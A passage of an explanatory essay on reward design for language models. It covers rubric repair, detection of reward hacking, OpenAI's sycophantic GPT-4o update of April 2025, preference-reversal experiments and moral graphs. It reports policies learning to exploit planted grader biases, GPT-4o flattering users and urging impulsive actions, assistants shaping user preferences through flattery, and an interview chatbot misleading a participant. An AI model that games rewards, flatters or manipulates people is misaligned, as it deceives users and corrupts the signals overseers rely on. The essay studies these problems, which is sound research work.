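2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric.
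4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until a revision adds the missing check. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

Repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer, apparently because some of the resulting repairs penalised good answers. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style.

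This remedy addresses the second fault, but it can repair only the omissions that the attacking model finds and the judge recognises. A criterion about where Paris is would not catch a false statement about something else. The evidence on reward hacking is also indirect, because the researchers compared finished policies and did not track whether quality declined during training.

### Revising a rubric during training

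Criteria can also be written during training, in response to what the policy does. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compare eight pairs of answers to each question at every step. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria.

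Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds an irrelevant detail about solubility and another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, but both get full marks. Rezaei and colleagues present the second addition as a desirable quality that the rubric fails to reward. However, sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this addition would reward a mistake. A model that writes criteria from the policy's own answers can easily turn errors in those answers into requirements.

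They also prove that the error in each training update is at most the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the policy is. Adding criteria therefore lowers this limit, but the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric is a true one with the right weight.

The method raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model. The table shows the win rates with and without a correction for answer length.

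| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same rubrics, revised during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but correcting for length removed the entire gain. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' finding about length, this time with criteria written by people. Revision added another 8.6 points, of which 2.4 remained after the correction.

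More recent systems train the policy and the model that writes its rubrics together. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the rubric writer for criteria that give the policy's answers different scores, cover different qualities, resemble an existing rubric and help the policy revise its answers. The resemblance matters because criteria can also separate answers by length or format rather than quality. The paper reports gains even for a version without the resemblance reward, but DeepSeek-V3.2 judged both the training and the final tests, so the tests could miss any weakness in that judge that the policy had learned to exploit.

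Starting from expert criteria still helps. *EvoRubric* (2026) reports a HealthBench score of 38.9 with fixed criteria written by a model, 41.8 with fixed expert criteria, and 44.6 when training revises the expert criteria. In *EvoLM* (2026), joint training produced a slightly better policy than training the rubric writer first (69.3% against 68.3%), even though the rubric writer trained first was more accurate on fixed pairs of answers. The main evidence for *Rubric Armor* is this kind of accuracy, which may be an imperfect guide to how well a rubric works as a reward.

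### Detecting a biased grader

Graders may also favour features unrelated to the criteria, such as self-praise. In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a grader has or when the policy starts to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature (particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a certain format) and recorded the reward with and without this bonus.

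The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight settings. On HealthBench questions, it learned to exploit a bias towards blessings by step 68, but one towards self-praise only by step 460. Biases took hold sooner when the favoured feature appeared more often in good answers early in training, because rewards for those answers also reinforced the feature. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

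Wang and colleagues then built an agent that searches training logs for the start of such behaviour. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compared early and late answers, narrowed down when they changed, and found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. Each log contained a single planted bias that the policy had exploited, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent would handle several biases at once or how often it would raise a false alarm. The agent doesn't change the grader, so someone still has to correct the reward.

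## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the limits of stated preferences

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Wang and colleagues knew which bias their policy would exploit because they had planted it, but nobody planted GPT-4o's sycophancy, which probably came in part from users' approval.

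OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, describes users' complaints that the model had become obsequious. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

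### What changed in training

OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

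A new signal can have this effect even if the old one does not change. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a quarter of the primary signal's weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.925 to 0.825. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3. The two answers tie when the thumbs signal has half the primary signal's weight, and above that point training favours flattery.

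OpenAI says the thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users click the same button whether they enjoyed the praise or got a correct answer.

It is less certain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, it wrote more cautiously that each of the changes may have played a part. Neither account reports a test that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs data is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

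### Why OpenAI released it

The model passed most of its tests, with generally good scores on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But reactions in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a sycophantic model would probably do well, because the test partly measured the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to get.

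OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No other test in the release process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

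OpenAI therefore had favourable test results but also a vague unease among its expert testers. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good. That seems sensible, but one episode is weak evidence that expert testers are more reliable than users. We would also need to know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

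The trial users were, in effect, asked about one answer at a time. A compliment on a business plan is pleasant to read, but by the twentieth compliment the user has learned that the model praises everything and that the earlier compliments were worthless as advice. Users cannot report this problem by clicking on a single answer, because it only shows across many answers. People can therefore approve of a model's individual answers and still reject its behaviour as a whole.

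The two accounts don't show that the same people did both. The trial group was small, the people who complained may have been different users, and OpenAI gives no figures for either group. Experiments in psychology provide direct evidence that one person can hold contradictory preferences, depending on how somebody asks.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known of these experiments used pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. This is one of the pairs.

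| Bet | Chance of winning | Amount won | Amount lost otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 173 students choose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

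Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Carelessness can't explain this imbalance, because random mistakes would go in both directions.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the two questions lead people to process the same information differently. A price is a sum of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a 33% chance of $16 needs a large one, so people tend to overprice it. When they choose between two bets, they can compare the chances of winning directly. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had almost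 no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03).

The students in these experiments bet no real money. In a third experiment, 14 students played for money, with careful instructions and a selling procedure that made it best to name an honest price. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with one of these students. He had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but had chosen the safe bet all three times. Lichtenstein showed him how he could lose points this way. She would sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 401. He would then own neither bet and have lost 149 points, and she could repeat the trades. He saw the problem at once but could not decide what to change. He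 would still be happier playing the safe bet, and he thought lowering his price for the long shot would only make him look rational.

Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the losing trades, and two refused to change any. Their considered answers therefore often differed from their first ones. But the interviewer pushed harder whenever a student resisted, so some may simply have given in. The same may have happened when the TASTE researchers discussed their disagreements.

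### How well preference reversal has held up

Preference reversal is among the sturdier findings about human judgement. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, who are used to betting. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott expected it to disappear under stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, describe it as empirically robust. In their two preregistered experiments, with 320 people in all, letting people see the other bet while they priced one made no measurable difference to how often they reversed.

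Researchers still disagree about what the reversals mean. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined earlier experiments and found that people's prices and choices agree more closely when they have an incentive to name an honest price. They argue that, with those incentives, stable preferences plus random error explain the data as well as any model could.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, found a different way to remove most of the reversals. They had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money, and took the sum at which someone picked the bet half the time as its value to that person. These values mostly agreed with people's choices between the bets. When the same people named prices directly, the usual strong reversals came back. People were fairly regular within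 each task, but choosing and pricing seemed to call on different ways of thinking.

This modestly supports training reward models on pairwise comparisons, since choices at least tend to agree with other choices. It gives less support to collecting scores and converting them into comparisons, as Baig and colleagues did with the TASTE proposals. A score out of five, like a price, requires the judge to express several qualities on one scale. A researcher might give a higher score to a proposal with a spectacular possible result but choose to fund a safer one. We can't infer from the experiments with bets how often this happens, but a developer could find out by asking the same judges for both scores and choices.

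### What happens when people give reasons

Asking people to think harder may not fix unreliable quick answers. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) concluded from two studies that introspection can reduce the quality of preferences and decisions. In the first, 49 college students tasted and rated strawberry jams, and their ratings were compared with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who simply rated the jams. In the second, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course.

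This probably happens because some reasons come to mind more easily than others. A student may like a jam for a balance of flavours that is hard to describe, but find it easy to say that the jam has too many lumps, and then lower the rating to match. Rubrics have a similar weakness if the criteria people can easily put into words are not the ones that make an answer good.

This finding rests on less evidence than preference reversal does. The jam study divided only 49 people between its conditions. Its use of expert opinion as the standard is also debatable, because a student who loves a jam that experts dislike isn't wrong about what they enjoy. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude is not in itself harmful, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. They instead measured how satisfied people later were with their choices, and reported that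 those who had given reasons were less satisfied. This is a better test because it compares people's choices with their own later opinions, but it comes from some of the same researchers.

Tasting jam gives an immediate experience that analysis can disturb, but a flaw in an experiment may be invisible until somebody works through the design. A reviewer therefore shouldn't judge a research proposal by instinct. Asking for reasons can still change the reviewer's judgement as well as explain it. A developer who wants both the judgement and the reasons could record the choice first, then the reasons, and then let the judge revise the choice. If many choices change, the developer will at least know that the order of the questions matters.

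### The same behaviour can fit opposite values

Another response is to infer what people want from what they do instead of asking them, but people also do things that don't benefit them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a study in which researchers removed some people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US elections, and those people then reported greater well-being. A system that took their daily use of Facebook as evidence of its value to them would have wrongly concluded that it was good for them.

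In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers a person's values by working back from their behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this can't succeed without an assumption about how people err. The paper splits a person into a reward, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes every bias and mistake. The learner observes only the actions, which many combinations of reward and planner could produce.

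If a ChatGPT user always chooses praise over frank criticism of a business plan, at least three explanations fit those choices perfectly.

| Value of praise | Value of criticism | How the user chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks whatever is worth more | Praise |
| 0 | 1 | Picks whatever is worth less | Praise |
| 0 | 0 | Picks praise regardless of its value | Praise |

More observations don't help, because all three explanations predict the same future choices. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a learner that knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, and the ambiguity remains. Any set of values can fit those choices if the planner is strange enough.

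The second and third rows look absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the first row into the second only means reversing the values and the rule for choosing, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The third row is simple too, since it needs no values.

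Their further argument, that a realistic account of human values and biases would be more complex than these degenerate ones, is weaker. They show convincingly that a realistic account would be complicated, because it would have to specify, for example, how much each bias affects each kind of decision. But any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, which is itself complicated, so the realistic account isn't necessarily longer than its rivals. The point about reversed values doesn't depend on this argument, and it is enough to show that we can't tell a person's values from their opposite by simplicity alone.

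In practice, choices are hard to interpret because people make errors such as undervaluing later benefits. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a plan. Praise is worth 1 to the user now, and criticism is worth nothing now but something later, when the plan improves. If the user gives later benefits their full weight, choosing praise means that the improvement is worth less than 1. If the user counts later benefits at a quarter of their value, the improvement could be worth anything up to 4. An assistant should offer praise to the first user, and criticism to the second if the improvement is worth more than 1, but both users choose praise.

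Watching the user in other situations would reveal more. People often plan to wait for a larger benefit when both options are in the future, then take the immediate one when the time comes. If the user books a critical review for next week but asks for praise today, short-sightedness is a natural explanation. But someone still has to decide that the booking shows what the user values and the request for praise is a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and point out that people constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them. They hope a few minimal ones will let a learner infer the rest from data.

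### How accurate the assumptions have to be

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but make random errors. The Bradley–Terry model applies this assumption to choices between two options. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to test what happens when the assumption is wrong. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much better. Across the simulations, wrong assumptions about a person's irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality did. When the learner had a correct model of the bias, some biases even helped it to infer the person's values.

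Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a more hopeful answer. They first prove a discouraging result, that a tiny difference between real behaviour and the learner's model of it can lead to a very large error about values. But the proof relies on biases designed to do the most damage on exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe. Under a condition that rules out such cases, they prove that

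$$\text{expected squared error in the inferred values} \le \frac{2}{c} \times D$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the learner's model of it, and $c$ describes how sharply the probabilities of actions depend on the person's values. If $c$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving $D$ halves this limit. Better models of how people behave would then lead steadily to better estimates of what they value. Roughly, the condition is that making chocolate more rewarding never leads somebody who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. In simulations and with real human data, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the estimated values.

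This result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Hong and colleagues set their problem aside by assuming that the data single out one set of values. The divergence $D$ also compares the model with real behaviour at the person's true values, and nobody can observe those values. A learner that reversed both the values and the rule for choosing would predict every click and seem to have no error. The assumptions have to come from outside the data, but if they are approximately right, the inferred values will often be approximately right too.

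### Systems that change what people want

Kanwal and Tran argue that a person's values change over time, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as fixed, if hard to observe. In their account, people have several layers of preference at once, from momentary wants to long-term commitments and values. These layers are shaped partly by interaction, including answering questions about them. An assistant that talks to the same person every day may therefore change the preferences its developers are training it to satisfy.

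Their evidence that technology has this kind of influence is suggestive. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. But the experiment showed an effect on mood, not a lasting change in values, and feeds differ from conversations.

Kanwal and Tran build on a mathematical model by Carroll and colleagues in which an AI system's actions can change the person's reward as well as the outside world. For example, a user who has ten conversations with an assistant might at first value a frank one at 3 and a flattering one at 1. After two flattering conversations, the user's tastes change, and a flattering one is now worth 4 and a frank one 1. Having no conversation is always worth 2. The total value depends on which tastes we use to calculate it.

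| What the assistant does | By the user's tastes at the time | By the original tastes | By the changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always frank | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Always flattering | 34 | 10 | 40 |
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A system trained to maximise approval as it goes along will flatter, because flattering scores 34 and not flattering scores 30. The user will then agree that this was right, since flattery scores much better by their changed tastes. It scores worse only by their original tastes, which they no longer have by the end. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help if people tire of flattery, as many apparently did in April 2025, but it would make the problem worse for a user who comes to depend on flattery.

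Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule, which allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes the person might have. In the example, flattery is worse than doing nothing by the original tastes, as is frankness by the changed ones, so the rule may leave the assistant doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran agree that the rule is too conservative to be useful.

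They propose to limit the influence instead. One limit caps how much a person would regret what happened, judged by their final preferences. By itself, this would allow the flattering assistant, since its user regrets nothing. They therefore add other limits, including one on how far different layers of preference may conflict and others meant to prevent manipulation. The proposal is conceptual, and somebody has to choose a number for each limit. A system would also have to estimate the person's changing preferences from behaviour, feedback and conversation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of evidence is ambiguous even when preferences stay the same.

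## Collecting reasons and values instead of preferences

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong thing to collect, even if better questions and better models of human error could make the data more accurate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A system that learns only the preferences can't determine how they should extend to new cases.

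Most research on aligning AI with human values relies on preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample probably overstates how common this is, because it came from papers citing four influential works, most of them about learning from human feedback. The researchers also agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a paper defined values (0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

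### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose two researchers prefer research proposal A to proposal B, one because A is more original and the other because A is more likely to work. A dataset of comparisons contains the same entry for both. If somebody revises A to make it more likely to work but less original, the second researcher will like it more and the first may switch to B. A model could not predict this difference from the dataset.

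Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept, because it expresses only that one option is better than another. Originality is a thick concept, because calling a proposal original both describes and praises it. A judge has to compare a proposal with the earlier work in its field to decide whether it is original, and a model that has learned which proposals people chose may not have learned to make that comparison.

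They also argue that some values have no common scale. In their example, a person can stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. The person may think that neither option is better without thinking that they are equal. If the options were equal, an extra $100 a year for moving would make moving the better choice, but someone torn between them would probably still be torn.

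A reward model can't represent this, because it gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. One alternative is to score each value separately. If one proposal gets 8 for originality and 4 for feasibility, and another gets 5 and 7, neither is better on both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide a decision into evaluating the options on each value, weighing the values against one another where possible, and then choosing. They accept single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. A system that separates these steps could leave the weighing to a person.

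If a person's preferences are incomplete and change over time, an assistant needs another standard to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using the standards of the assistant's role. In their view, a good assistant admits when it is uncertain what the person wants and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It may put the person's values ahead of an immediate request, and it respects other people's interests.

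Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much preference training already works this way, since annotators usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which they would personally enjoy. Users who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT, however, aren't applying any stated standard. But someone still has to set the standards for each role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, so the problem becomes reaching agreement instead of measuring preferences.

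### Could richer preferences do the same job?

A defender of preferences can reply that the options need fuller descriptions that include the assistant's reasons. Instead of choosing between two answers, a person could choose between an assistant that gives a frank opinion because the user is about to invest their savings and one that gives the same opinion to sound clever. Anyone who cares about the assistant's motives will prefer the first. Economists have made similar adjustments, such as disregarding choices that people make because of an addiction.

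This reply is right in principle, since an ordering of sufficiently detailed descriptions can distinguish almost any two cases, but the number of comparisons is a practical problem. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 descriptions and 523,776 pairs, and twenty features produce about 550 billion pairs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a bare list of such comparisons would take enormous space and give little guidance about new choices. A defender could shorten the list by assuming, for instance, that each feature adds a fixed amount to an option's worth, but that assumption is already a theory of how values work.

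In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue mainly for collecting reasons and values instead of preferences. Any method of correcting preferences depends on judgements that the preferences don't supply, such as which choices to blame on addiction or what counts as being fully informed. Deciding what to ask people also depends on such judgements. For example, to find out whether somebody values integrity, an interviewer would ask about cases where honesty is unkind or keeping a promise requires a sacrifice, and has to understand integrity already to think of those questions. Edelman and colleagues recommend stating these assumptions openly in "thick models of value", which specify what form a value takes but not which values people should hold.

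The argument shows that preferences are not enough on their own, but not that they are useless when supplemented. Thick models are not enough on their own either, because somebody has to decide which considerations are part of living well and which are only means to an end. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on which works better in practice, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Their main worked example is an experiment that three of them had already run.

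### Interviews about a hard question

The experiment in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) had 500 American participants, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded it, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report by the Meaning Alignment Institute. Each participant chose one of three questions and considered how ChatGPT should respond. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

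Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough. Only intimacy counts as a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participants. If a participant offered a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan protected, or for a story about a past choice or a person they admired. It then wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant could ask it to change the card. The system merged cards that would direct attention to the same things.

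In one published interview, a participant first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own decisions, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome. The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to attend to things like actions that fit the user's beliefs.

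She approved the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was about its interactions with her, and accepted it without adding her condition. That was misleading, because the project was looking for values to guide a model that everybody would use. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts are illusory because slogans hide compatible values, but part of this conflict disappeared only because the chatbot left out her condition.

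### How votes become a graph

A collection of cards doesn't show which one to follow, so Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which cards were wiser in a given context. They count value B as wiser than value A if a person who learns to choose by B no longer needs A, because B either clarifies what mattered about A or balances A with other values.

People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone moving from one card to another. In a story about the homework question, a person moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" after realising that both aim at a sense of achievement and that curiosity can be the stronger motive. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers built what they call a moral graph by drawing an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the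 context, whenever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser.

To find the winning card for each context, they used PageRank, with arrows between cards in place of citations between papers. In a common version, the score of card $v$ is

$$s(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{k(u)}$$

The sum covers every card $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $k(u)$ is the number of arrows that leave $u$. Suppose the only arrows run from cards X, Y and Z to card A, and from A to card D. X, Y and Z score 0.15 each, A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60. Counting incoming arrows would rank A first, but PageRank ranks D first because participants judged D wiser than A, which was itself judged wiser than three other cards.

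A value that few people thought of can therefore win if others recognise it as wiser, but the result also depends heavily on individual arrows. With three stories each, 500 participants could cast at most 1,500 votes, or 15 on average for each of the graph's 100 arrows. In the example, a few people who found one story persuasive could decide the winner. The method also assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than X, then D is wiser than X. Klingefjord and colleagues say this seems to hold over one step but needs more testing.

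### What the trial found

The trial produced 85 distinct cards. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of them arrived at a card. The graph contained only one small loop of circular judgements, and the researchers ignored its arrows. They also made no recommendation in about 4% of cases, where they found no value that could balance the competing ones.

About 89% of participants felt well represented. After seeing one neighbouring card that others had voted wiser than their own and one that others had voted less wise, 89% thought their own card's position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues also describe the second figure as the share of people who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. The fairness question doesn't support that, because people can accept a ranking as fair and still think it is wrong.

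For comparison, the researchers ran two 300-person trials of the method from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an Anthropic project that gathered principles from the public to train a language model. Participants in these trials voted on short written statements. The moral graph got higher ratings on every relevant question. Some of this advantage may come from the interview itself, since people may feel better represented after a chatbot has asked about their lives.

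Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the graph brought out expertise. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, the participant had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited to one value and one question. Only 22% of the 60 conversations produced that value, and the rest produced 19 others.

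Another test measured whether cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants picked cards as wise 38.2% of the time when the cards were written for their own question, and 38.3% of the time when they were written for other questions. The researchers take this as a sign that values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are too general, since advice that applies equally well to an abortion and unfinished homework may give a model little guidance on either. The system had also chosen cards similar to each participant's own value, which would tend to bring the two figures closer together.

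All the participants were American, and GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people's votes, and that the wisest value for a human adviser may not suit a language model. A simple check would be to have GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story for the opposite move, from curiosity to discipline, and count how many people accept it.

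### Training a model on the graph

The trial produced a graph but no trained model. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to use the graph. In one, a language model identifies the context of a conversation and finds the highest-ranked card for that context. People or another model then rate how well each possible response follows the card. In the other, a model writes a response based on each relevant card, and developers use the order of the cards to make pairwise comparisons for training a reward model.

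The second way produces the same kind of data that ordinary preference training uses, but developers can trace each comparison to a card, a context and the people who voted. If the model misbehaves, they can look for the value responsible, though training could still teach it to exploit a flawed reward model.

Later uses of moral graphs are mostly proposals. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the graphs could help an assistant find out whether a user who asks about health wants vitality or just better test results. They could also guide AI representatives that negotiate regulations on the public's behalf. The second use would require far more participants and much better evidence that a graph's arrows stay the same when somebody else writes the stories.

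### Rankings with reasons at OpenAI

OpenAI later gathered reasons from about 1,000 people in 19 countries without interviewing them (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants did not read OpenAI's Model Spec. A reasoning model applied the Spec to rank the same responses, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

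People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI warns that this model had already trained on data about human preferences. It might have agreed with people nearly as often without seeing the Spec. Comparing its rankings of the responses with and without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributes.

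OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach had missed. Staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

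Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned the same participants' criteria into a rubric for each of 986 prompts. People had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In the full version, a criterion that a response meets contributes

$$\bar{r} \times n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average rating and $n$ is the number of people who gave one. An average of 5 from 16 people therefore counts the same as a single person's 10. This gives individuals a lot of influence, because only the author rated a criterion that a participant had written.

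The full rubrics sometimes contain contradictory criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to include relevant Islamic context, while another is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. It is easier to use, but, as with the moral graph, some of the agreement it shows comes from leaving out conflicting views.

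Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics against 982 people's rankings of new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ordering on about 75% of pairs, and the short version of the rubrics did as well as the full one. The criteria therefore contain information about preferences. Testing whether they contain more than the original rankings did would require comparing the rubrics' predictions with those of a reward model fitted to those rankings.

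Another advantage of criteria over rankings is that people can dispute a single criterion and remove it. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short rubric rewards a response for encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Anyone who thinks an assistant shouldn't promote this can remove the criterion and see whether the same model still scores higher.

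### Constitutions and the Model Spec

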